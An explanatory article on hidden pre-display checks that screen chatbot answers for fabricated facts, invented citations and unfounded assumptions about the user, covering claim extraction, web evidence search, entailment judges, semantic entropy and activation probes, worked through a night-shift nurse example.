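# Hidden checks on chatbot answers for invented facts and false assumptions about the user

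## What a hidden fabrication check is

A hidden fabrication check is a step, invisible to the user, that examines a chatbot's draft answer for invented material before the answer appears on screen. The part of the system that does this, called the checker, may be a second language model, a small classifier, a database lookup or a mix of these. It looks for invented facts about the world and about the user, and one short exchange can contain both.

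Suppose a user writes, "I'm a nurse on night shifts. How do I sleep better?" The model drafts this reply: "As a mother working nights, you need a bedroom that is properly dark. A 2021 trial in Oslo found that nurses who wore dark glasses on the way home slept 52 minutes longer." The Oslo trial was invented for this example. A fabrication is a specific claim that a model produces without any basis. Much of the literature uses the looser term "hallucination".

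The word "mother" in the opening phrase is a different kind of fault. It is an unfounded assumption, meaning a claim about the user that nothing they have said or shared supports. The user mentioned a job and a shift pattern, but said nothing about children or being a woman. The assumption may still be true, since many nurses are mothers, and a nurse who is one might not notice it.

### Why models produce both faults

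A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. Grammar recurs throughout that text, so the model learns it well, but some facts appear only once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), derives a minimum error rate from a formal link between generating statements and judging them. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has finished only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

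References to articles and books have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though authors and publishers repeat them in so many places that a model ought to learn them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. The Oslo trial is an error of this type.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly discourage it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They also tried a simple check on 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not.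 With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, while the share of wrong answers fell by nearly twice as much, from about 28% to about 9%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank the model lower with the check than without it.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots can ever stop inventing facts. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, argues that invention is structurally inevitable, and that filters and web search reduce it without ending it because the underlying model still predicts likely words. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Nobody would want such a chatbot, but the example shows that some part of the system has to turn a bad guess into an abstention or a correction. A hidden check is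 one candidate for that role.

The tendency to produce plausible text probably explains "mother" as well, though the evidence for this is thinner. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran scripted conversations with three small open models. Stereotyped hobbies, foods, drinks and character traits shifted the models' internal representation of the user, and for gender this sometimes happened even after the user had stated their gender. The cues did not include occupations, but inferring "woman" from "nurse" is a similar step. Researchers use the term over-inference for claims about a user that go beyond the evidence, and Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, found it in all twelve models they tested.

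A chatbot could ask the user instead of assuming, but training seems to discourage this. *It Depends* (2025) attributes the shortage of clarifying questions to training data that rarely contains them and to human raters who often prefer a long answer that covers every case. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which models were 77.5% less likely than people to make the conversational moves that establish what both sides know. Developers also have to avoid annoying users with too many questions. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also counts needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a failing.

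### Errors against the world, a document and the user

Whether a claim is an error depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) builds its definition on this point. Every check needs a reference "world", which may be the real world, a document or the conversation history, and a rule for which source takes priority when two conflict.

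The reference for a claim about the world is the real world. If a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, it is wrong because Jon Fosse won. The reference for a summary is the document the user supplied. If a news story reports that a company missed its forecasts and the summary reports that it beat them, the summary is wrong, whatever the company really earned. The reference for a claim about the user is what the user has said or shared, which a checker can keep as a record of stated facts. In the night-shift case, that record contains three facts: the user is a nurse, works nights, and wants to sleep better.

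These references can conflict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model replies "Paris", a checker that consults the web would pass the reply because Paris did host the Games, but one that consults the document would fail it.

Contradicting a fact is also different from making one up, and *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of hallucinations, treats them as separate errors. If a model gives the wrong year for a real trial, a good source will show the right year. But no source mentions the Oslo trial, so a search for it would find nothing. Similarly, nothing in the user's message contradicts the claim that the user is a mother. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) repeats an older scheme that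 lists conflicts with the user's input, the context and established facts. That scheme would miss the claim about motherhood, which conflicts with none of them.

A checker needs a policy for claims that are neither confirmed nor refuted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues allow three verdicts (true, false and unknown) and count only false claims as hallucinations. The checker could then mark both faults in the draft "unknown" and not count them, unless the designer adds a rule that anything missing from the record is false. Sun and colleagues are stricter about claims about users: a claim that goes beyond the evidence fails even if it matches the person's real profile. They do allow a single common-sense step, so "you probably sleep during the day" would pass. The stricter rule seems right for this purpose because a chatbot knows only what the user has told it about their life, so a lucky guess has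 no more evidence behind it than an unlucky one.

### The four steps

The check consists of picking out the claims, finding evidence, scoring each claim and acting on the result.

The night-shift draft splits into at least five claims: the user is a mother; the user works nights; a dark bedroom helps; a 2021 Oslo trial tested dark glasses on nurses; and the nurses who wore them slept 52 minutes longer. The claim about motherhood is the easiest to miss because the draft never asserts it. An opening phrase takes it for granted, which linguists call a presupposition. The checker also has to preserve hedges. "If you have children at home" doesn't claim that the user has children, so a checker that drops the "if" will wrongly flag the sentence.

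The checker then needs evidence suited to each claim. For the trial, it can search medical databases or the web, or look for signs of invention inside the model. For the claims about motherhood and night work, it consults the record of stated facts.

The score is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be unsupported, usually from 0 to 1. It is often based on entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. "I'm a nurse on night shifts" entails that the user works nights, but not that the user has a child. A reasonable checker might give 0.05 to the claim that the user works nights, 0.90 to the claim that the user is a mother, and 0.95 to the claim about the trial.

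Finally, the system acts on the claims that score too high. It can delete a claim, soften it, rewrite the sentence, ask the user a question or withhold the whole answer. In this example, it changes the opening to "Since you work nights, you need a bedroom that is properly dark" and deletes the sentence about Oslo. Deciding whether to keep the advice about dark glasses is harder, because the advice could be sound even though its support was invented.

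### What "hidden" can mean

A check is hidden in the strongest sense when the user does not know it exists. It is hidden in a weaker sense when the user knows, perhaps from a help page, that the company screens its answers, but cannot see which claims failed or how they scored. A check is also hidden when the user sees only the changed answer. For example, the reply may open with "Since you work nights", with no sign that an earlier draft said "As a mother".

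These senses of "hidden" overlap in practice. In the two-answer check on Gemini 3 Pro, a user would see either an answer or an abstention, but not the second answer used to decide which to show. A tool that underlines doubtful sentences for the reader is not hidden in any of these senses, even if it runs the same software. In the nurse's case, a silent repair spares the user a wrong guess about their family but also removes the only sign that the model made one.

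### How to measure a checker

A checker scores each claim, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim counts as failed. The table shows ten hypothetical claims, four of them fabricated, with the threshold at 0.5.

| Claim | Score | Fabrication? | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.70 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 0.55 | No | Yes |
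| F | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| G | 0.25 | No | No |
| H | 0.15 | No | No |
| I | 0.10 | No | No |
| J | 0.05 | No | No |

Recall is the share of real fabrications that the checker catches. It catches A, B and D but misses F, so recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of sound claims that the checker wrongly flags. It flags C and E out of six sound claims, so the rate is 2 out of 6, or 33%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fabrications, here 3 out of 5, or 60%.

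Moving the threshold improves some measures and worsens others. At 0.75, the checker flags only A and B, so precision rises to 100% and the false positive rate drops to zero, but recall falls to 50%. At 0.2, it catches all four fabrications but also flags half of the sound claims.

Precision also depends on how common fabrications are. Suppose the same checker, set back to 0.5, examines 100 claims, of which only four are fabrications. It still catches three, but it also wrongly flags a third of the 96 sound claims, which is 32. Only 3 of its 35 flags are right, so precision is about 9%, even though recall and the false positive rate are unchanged.

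AUC ("area under the curve") describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the checker scores a random fabrication above a random sound claim, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 24 pairs of one fabrication and one sound claim. The fabrication scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875.

Two checks with the same overall score can make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges on responses that should have followed a supplied document. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and pplx, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability, tied at about 82.7% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty responses caught and the share of sound ones passed. But pplx caught 68.5% of faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound ones,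 while gpt-6-sol caught 94.1% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Since the test had 943 faulty and 1,732 sound responses, about 92% of pplx's flags were correct, compared with 64% of gpt-6-sol's. A company would pick gpt-6-sol if it mainly feared letting inventions through, and pplx if it mainly feared deleting good sentences.

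## Checking claims against outside sources

The test behind that comparison supplied a document with every response. A chatbot that answers from memory has no such document, so its checker has to find one. Before searching, most published checkers also rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, and drop claims that can't be checked.

Letting the chatbot search before it writes makes checking easier but doesn't replace it. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard that tests how well models summarize documents they were given. Its October 2026 results show that even the latest models still invent material on this test, at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for those made by Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

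### FActScore, SAFE and WikiChat

The method took its present shape in FActScore, a program for comparing chatbots. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three chatbots of the time for biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that carry one piece of information each, and looked them up in Wikipedia. The score for an answer is a fraction:

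score = supported claims ÷ all checkable claims

On average, 58.3% of the facts ChatGPT stated were supported, compared with 71.5% for Perplexity, which could use a search engine. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also wrote a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies without these passages, it gave them a score of 90%. With the passages, it gave them 65%, much closer to the human score of 58%. The best versions of the program came within two percentage points of the human score, but the false claims it passes and the true claims it fails can cancel out in an average, and a hidden check has to be right about each individual claim.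 Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *WikiChat* that the program's error rate on individual claims was 13%.

Another weakness of the fraction for this purpose is that it gives every fact the same weight, as *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, explains. An answer with 39 sound claims and one invented drug dose would score 97.5%.

In SAFE (2024), Wei and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. SAFE rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, discards facts irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five searches for each of the rest. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues used 786 facts from biographies to compare both programs with three annotators who could consult the whole internet. They also built BAFE, which tries a Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only for each fact the page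 doesn't support.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

FActScore does badly here mainly because it checks claims against only one page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

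FActScore and SAFE grade finished answers, whereas WikiChat runs a hidden check before the user sees a reply. It writes an answer with an ordinary language model, splits the answer into claims, retrieves two Wikipedia passages for each, and keeps only the claims that the passages support. It then combines these with facts from a separate search to draft a reply, and shows the user only the revised version. About a third of the language model's claims failed the check. Crowdworkers found support in Wikipedia for 97.3% of the claims in WikiChat's replies, compared with 66.1% for GPT-4 alone. This gap somewhat overstates WikiChat's advantage, because true statements missing from Wikipedia counted as errors for GPT-4, whereas WikiChat was built to delete them. Still, GPT-4 scored only 56% on obscure topics, and in a trial with 40 people, users who praised its answers had often not noticed the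 errors in them.

The GPT-4 version of WikiChat was accurate but slow and expensive, taking 26.6 seconds per reply and costing about 20 cents per claim. A much smaller model, which Semnani and colleagues trained to imitate it, took 7.6 seconds and reached 91.1% accuracy.

### Splitting the draft without losing its meaning

The sentence about Oslo in the night-shift draft splits naturally into two claims, one about the trial and one about its result. A program that splits as finely as it can might add "A trial took place in Oslo in 2021", "Some nurses wear dark glasses" and "Some nurses travel home after work". These three are surely true, so the sentence would score three out of five even though the study is invented.

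Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting claims into smaller ones has no natural stopping point. A program could divide a claim about California's ban on plastic bags until one of the pieces is that California exists. They also show how a claim can lose context it needs. Suppose an answer correctly says that John Smith defended government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the program shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may turn up his opposition to rules on AI or health care, and the checker will then reject a true sentence.

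Their own program, Claimify, first keeps only the parts of a sentence that someone could verify. It then looks for ambiguity and checks whether readers who had seen the question and the surrounding text would agree on one meaning. Finally, it writes out claims that stand alone, with brackets around any words it had to infer. For the Oslo sentence, it might write, "In a 2021 trial in Oslo, nurses who wore dark glasses on the way home slept 52 minutes longer [than nurses who did not]." It would have to infer the bracketed words because the draft never states who the comparison group was.

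Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The source text supported 99% of the claims it extracted, and in 80.6% of cases a claim carried enough context for a Google search. In another 11.5%, restoring the missing words changed the verdict. In the remaining 7.9%, the verdict stayed the same, but the evidence supported only the shortened claim. SAFE and two other methods kept enough context in about 78% of cases, so Claimify's lead on this measure is small. Claimify also drops any sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve. That is sensible for a fact-checker that needs clear claims, but in a hidden check it would leave any invented facts in those sentences unchecked.

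Two systems from August 2026 aim to make claims both small and complete. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a core statement from its qualifiers. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes a statement about France's population with qualifiers for the date and the territory. The checker searches for the whole claim but marks each part separately. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human ones by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, an older method that passes or fails each claim as a whole. The gain in accuracy is modest, but marking the parts separately would make errors easier to correct. If the Oslo trial were real and had taken place in 2019, the checker could correct the year and keep the rest.

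*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks most sentences whole. The program draws a graph of the things a sentence names and the links between them. If the graph is connected and compact, it checks the sentence in one piece. If the graph is long or has separate parts, it checks each link individually. When evidence for a link is missing, the program writes a fuller claim around that link and searches again. Across five underlying models, the program had the best average score of the methods compared.

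*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that the model that splits the draft into claims can also introduce mistakes. These seem to be rare with recent models. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a hand check of 410 claims found one that misstated the answer and 13 that made no sense without their context. A less obvious danger is that the model corrects the draft while splitting it. If the draft gives the wrong year for a real trial and the splitting model writes the right one, the checker passes a claim that the draft never made, and the user still gets the wrong year. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to copy claims word for word. But the copied claims then keep every "they" and "it" that the rewriting step was meant to replace.

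### Deciding what is checkable

No source can confirm an opinion or a hypothetical, so most programs filter claims before they search. VeriScore's strict filter keeps only verifiable claims. According to its definition, quoted in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a verifiable claim describes a single event or state and can be checked against a reliable source such as Wikipedia. Personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions and advice don't count.

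This filter changes the night-shift draft's score. The claims that the user is a mother and works nights are checked against the record of stated facts, which leaves three claims about the world. If the search supports the advice about a dark bedroom but neither claim about Oslo, the draft scores one out of three. VeriScore's definition excludes "you need a bedroom that is properly dark" because it is advice, so the score falls to zero out of two. The lower score is harmless here, but the same filter would let bad medical advice through without a search. A health chatbot would do better to turn advice into the factual claim behind it, in this case that darkness helps people sleep during the day.

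Metropolitansky and Larson measured the trade-off on sentences that people had labelled by hand. VeriScore extracted claims from only 68% of the sentences that contained a factual claim. SAFE extracted claims from 99.5% of them, but also from nearly all the sentences that contained none. A hidden check should probably extract too many claims, as SAFE does, rather than too few, because a needless search costs money while a skipped sentence reaches the user unchecked.

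### Finding the evidence

For the Oslo trial, the checker might search for "night-shift nurses dark glasses sleep trial Oslo 2021". The query should leave out anything personal about the user, because it goes to an outside company. The results may include real research on light and shift work, but nothing that matches the trial.

It is unclear how long the checker should keep searching. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches per fact often returned duplicates and sometimes noise that misled the judge, and BAFE did better with one. *SAGE* (2025), a checker for short answers, instead summarises the results of each search and uses them to refine the next query. The extra rounds are meant to make it more reliable on ambiguous cases. These findings can both be right, because refining a query is different from repeating it. In the Oslo case, a useful second search would drop the city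 and the year, in case the draft had garbled a real study from somewhere else.

Searching claim by claim is slow. Rajendhran and colleagues found that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, and about 100 seconds, to check one 14-sentence answer. They trained a single model with 8 billion parameters to check all the claims in one pass. The model uses each sentence of the draft as a search query, then reads all the results together and lists the claims with their verdicts. This was 6.6 times faster, which brings the wait down to about 15 seconds, and its scores for whole answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. On individual claims, it matched both VeriScore's claim and its verdict only 66% of the time, gave a different verdict 18% of the time, and missed the claim 15% of the time.

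Shorter answers also help. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts were supported in 100-word versions and 90.5% in 500-word versions. The share apparently fell because the model ran out of things it knew well. A longer answer therefore gives the checker more claims to look up, and a larger share of them are unsupported.

### When the search finds nothing

WikiChat and ElementCheck have a separate verdict for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Other judges allow only two verdicts. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains compact judges to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the document entails the claim. Such a judge would answer "no" for the Oslo trial, just as it would if a source had shown that the trial failed.

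A missing source is weaker evidence that a claim is false than a source that contradicts it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from a page that should have mentioned them if they were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. The annotators were wrong about three, typically because the information was on a different page. Wikipedia was wrong in one case, where its text credited a film with several awards for its director but a table showed only one.

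An empty search is stronger evidence against a claim when a true claim of that kind would usually turn up. Suppose half of the claims that reach this step are true, and the search never finds support for an invented one. If the search finds support for 95% of the true claims, a claim without support has about a 5% chance of being true. If it finds support for only 40% of them, the chance is about 38%. A clinical trial normally leaves a paper or a registry entry, so an empty search is strong evidence against the trial in Oslo. An actor's private donations or a village shop's opening hours may leave no trace online.

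A designer could therefore set the rule by type of claim, failing a study that no database lists but only softening a local detail that the search can't confirm. A single strict rule is simpler, but it can frustrate users. In WikiChat's trial, six people complained that it had not answered some of their requests directly. Semnani and colleagues checked and found that Wikipedia lacked the information.

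### Small judges and large ones

The cheapest judge is a small entailment model, which takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested an early example, MiniCheck (2024), on about 3,000 facts from the FActScore biographies. MiniCheck was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o, which scored 84%, but much faster and cheaper. A small model needs special training to do this well. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the general-purpose Llama 3.1 scored 48.5 on summaries of news articles with 8 billion parameters and 77.7 with 405 billion.

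The usual test for such judges is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label. In November 2026, its leaderboard was led by "decision models" such as Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability instead of text. The best of them, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. A related model with 9 billion parameters scored 77.8%. Hobbs and Hinson warn that a gap of a point or less may not reflect a real difference, since the margin of error on their own result is about two points wide.

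Hobbs and Hinson also compared two decision models with a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) on a sample of 2,992 claims. The decision models each kept about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. The frontier model kept 80% and caught 80%. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson sell, combines all three models and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. It kept 82.5% and caught 77.5%, but its overall lead over the frontier model alone was not statistically significant.

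Two of the datasets matter for chatbots. On long news articles with multi-sentence summaries, one decision model caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore caught 33. Much of the gain came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which is good evidence that splitting is worth the extra work. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists, all the leading systems scored around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Questions like the nurse's are probably closer to ExpertQA than to news summaries.

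Small judge models are much cheaper than frontier models. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM (2026), a panel of ten small open models that came within 2.9 points of a frontier judge at about 1/64 of the price. They also cite a system that sends a claim to a frontier model only when a decision model has low confidence. This changed the cost more than the accuracy. Such arrangements depend on the models making different mistakes.

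All these judges receive the right document with the claim, whereas a large model with web search has to find it first. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to search the web and label the names, dates and other specifics. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. On a sample of 50 details from real chatbot answers, its labels matched a human's 84% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, though errors planted in Wikipedia text are easier to look up than most. Obeso and colleagues give no price per answer, but they call this kind of labelling expensive and use it only to produce training data for a cheaper detector. SAFE's 49 cents and BAFE's 7 cents per answer suggest the range at 2025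 prices.

These figures are similar to those for the small judges, but the task is harder, because even an entailment model with 80% accuracy is no help if the search returns the wrong page. A judge with no evidence has to rely on what it learned in training. *HAD* trained a detector with 14 billion parameters that works without search. It told faulty answers from sound ones 89% of the time on its own test, but it often missed plain factual errors because it lacked the background knowledge to recognise them. For the Oslo trial, it would be sensible to have a large model plan the searches and a small one compare the results with the claim.

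### Citations

A citation is easier to check than most claims because it names something that either exists or doesn't. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that a program can test whether a web address exists but can't test a free-text claim the same way. The draft's "a 2021 trial in Oslo" gives the checker little to match. If the draft had given a title, authors and a journal, the checker could have looked them up in a bibliographic database.

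Invented references are common enough to justify checking for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers posted on four large repositories in 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. An audit cited in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) found that the share of biomedical papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Expert readers can miss them. The company GPTZero found 100 in papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2025, although three to five reviewers had read each paper.

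Some faulty references point to papers that don't exist, while others give wrong details for real ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references were total fabrications and that all 100 had several details wrong. The checker should delete a reference to an invented paper but can often correct a wrong year, so it must identify which detail is wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticizes several commercial tools for returning only "real" or "fake". *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, tests both whether a reference exists and whether its details match.

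Even good tools leave some cases in doubt. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes how automated reference checks at two machine-learning conferences in 2026, ICLR and NeurIPS, sent suspicious references to human reviewers. A hidden check has no human reviewer, so it needs a rule for deciding those cases.

A real source may also fail to support the sentence that cites it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* calls this fault more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Hobbs and Hinson give an example from their own company, where an AI-drafted message credited a lawyer with winning an appeal that he had only written about. A lookup would have found both the lawyer and the case, so to catch the error, the checker has to fetch the text and give it to an entailment judge, as with any other claim. The presence of a citation doesn't indicate whether a sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found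 citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Invented references can also end up in the sources that checkers rely on. Once a published paper cites a study that doesn't exist, a web search for the study's title will find that citation. A careful checker therefore looks for the study's own record in a journal or registry and ignores mere mentions of it. Similarly, if a health blog had copied the Oslo trial from an earlier chatbot answer, a search would find the blog, and a judge that accepted it as evidence would mark the trial as supported.

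## Reading signs of invention inside the model

A checker can also look for evidence in the model that wrote the draft, which avoids slow searches and contaminated web pages. A model often behaves differently when it makes something up than when it repeats a fact it learned well. Its word choices may be less certain, or it may answer the same question differently the next time. These signs help the checker estimate how likely the model is to have invented a claim, but they can't confirm that the claim is true.

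### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The simplest check treats a low probability as a warning, and Obeso and colleagues tried two versions of it. The perplexity of a single written token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which one it wrote.

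Neither measure separates doubt about facts from doubt about wording. After "Night workers sleep better in a room that is", the model might divide its probability among "dark", "properly" and "completely". All three could lead to the same true claim, but the next token will look doubtful. A token can also look certain when the fact is doubtful. If the model splits "Oslo" into "Os" and "lo", then "lo" is almost certain after "Os", whether or not the trial exists. Obeso and colleagues score a name by its most doubtful token, which deals with the "lo" problem but not the wording problem.

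### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Repeated sampling gets around differences in wording by comparing the meanings of whole answers. The checker has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice. The model should repeat a fact it learned well, while an invented one is likely to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday did. A minimal version of this check made Gemini 3 Pro decline to answer when its two attempts disagreed.

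Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, turns the amount of disagreement into a number. In the version that Obeso and colleagues tested, the model gives ten answers, and a second model, GPT-4.1, groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "The trial took place in Oslo" and "Oslo hosted the trial" pass this test. "The trial took place in Norway" doesn't belong with them, because it follows from them but they don't follow from it. The formula is:

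H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, and the sum runs over all meanings. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the checker asks the model ten times where the trial of dark glasses took place. Five answers name Oslo, three name Bergen and two name Stockholm:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

If all ten answers name Oslo, the only share is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so H is 0.

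| How the ten answers divide | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently, because the formula doesn't measure truth. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had named Canberra ten times, so no threshold can separate the two cases. A model might be consistently wrong because its training text repeats a mistake or because it relies on a stereotype. If it associates nursing with mothers, it might write "as a mother" in all ten drafts.

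Obeso and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. If the wrong answers had always matched, semantic entropy would have done no better than guessing, but it reached an AUC of 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Most persistent errors therefore seem to have varied from one attempt to the next. The lower figure might mean that the larger model repeats its mistakes more often, but the test wasn't designed to show that.

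Long answers are harder to check because they contain many claims and there is no single question to ask again. Obeso and colleagues cut the draft just before each name, date or figure and had the model continue it ten times. If they cut the Oslo sentence after "slept", the continuations might be "52 minutes longer", "40 minutes longer" and "an hour longer", and the variation would rightly suggest that the figure was invented. But if they cut it after "A 2021 trial in", the model could mention real trials in many different cities, so variation there would be weak evidence of invention. This is probably one reason semantic entropy reached an AUC of only 0.71 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

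The method also takes a lot of computation. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports about 64 checkable details in an average long answer from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Generating ten continuations for each would produce 640 extra pieces of text and almost 2,900 pairs to compare. Researchers have trained small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity without sampling, but these are less accurate than the full method.

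The checker could ask the model whether it made something up. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from a model's answer back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination. On short trivia answers, the AUCs were 0.81 to 0.89. On long answers, they were 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models to answer the question barely helped.

### How a probe works

A model's internal activity can contain signs that a detail is invented, even if the model doesn't report the invention when asked. As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict a property of the token, in this case whether it belongs to an invented detail.

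To get examples for training one, Obeso and colleagues had five open models write long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and told them to include as many specific details as possible. Some prompts asked for references, and others asked about landmark American court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, figures and citations, searched the web for each, and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The last two labels both counted as invention, so a true but obscure detail could be wrongly counted as invented. Labelling each answer cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds.

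Claude sometimes invented things too. In one case, it flagged a $5 million investment by Accel Partners that the answer never mentioned. The program therefore discards any label whose text doesn't match the answer word for word.

The remaining labelling mistakes limit what a probe can learn. In the test with planted errors, Claude missed about one error in five and wrongly flagged about one correct detail in six. It correctly labelled every planted error it checked, so all the misses were errors it hadn't picked out for checking. These misses do limited harm, because training gives text outside the checked details only a tenth of the weight. The false flags are probably worse, since they teach the probe to treat some true details as invented. Having a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 of the test answers instead raised the probes' AUC by only about 0.01.

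The probe itself is a logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b. The formula converts this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −3 gives 0.05. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reads layer 76 of 80, where each token has 8,192 activations, so the probe consists of 8,193 numbers. It adds almost no computation to writing the answer and can score each token as soon as it appears.

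Most details are several tokens long, and the mistake may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. The score for a detail is therefore the highest score among its tokens. If the three words in "52 minutes longer" scored 0.91, 0.15 and 0.10, the detail would score 0.91, whereas an average of 0.39 might let it pass. During training, the probe learns from every token at first, then gradually shifts to learning mainly from the highest-scoring token in each detail.

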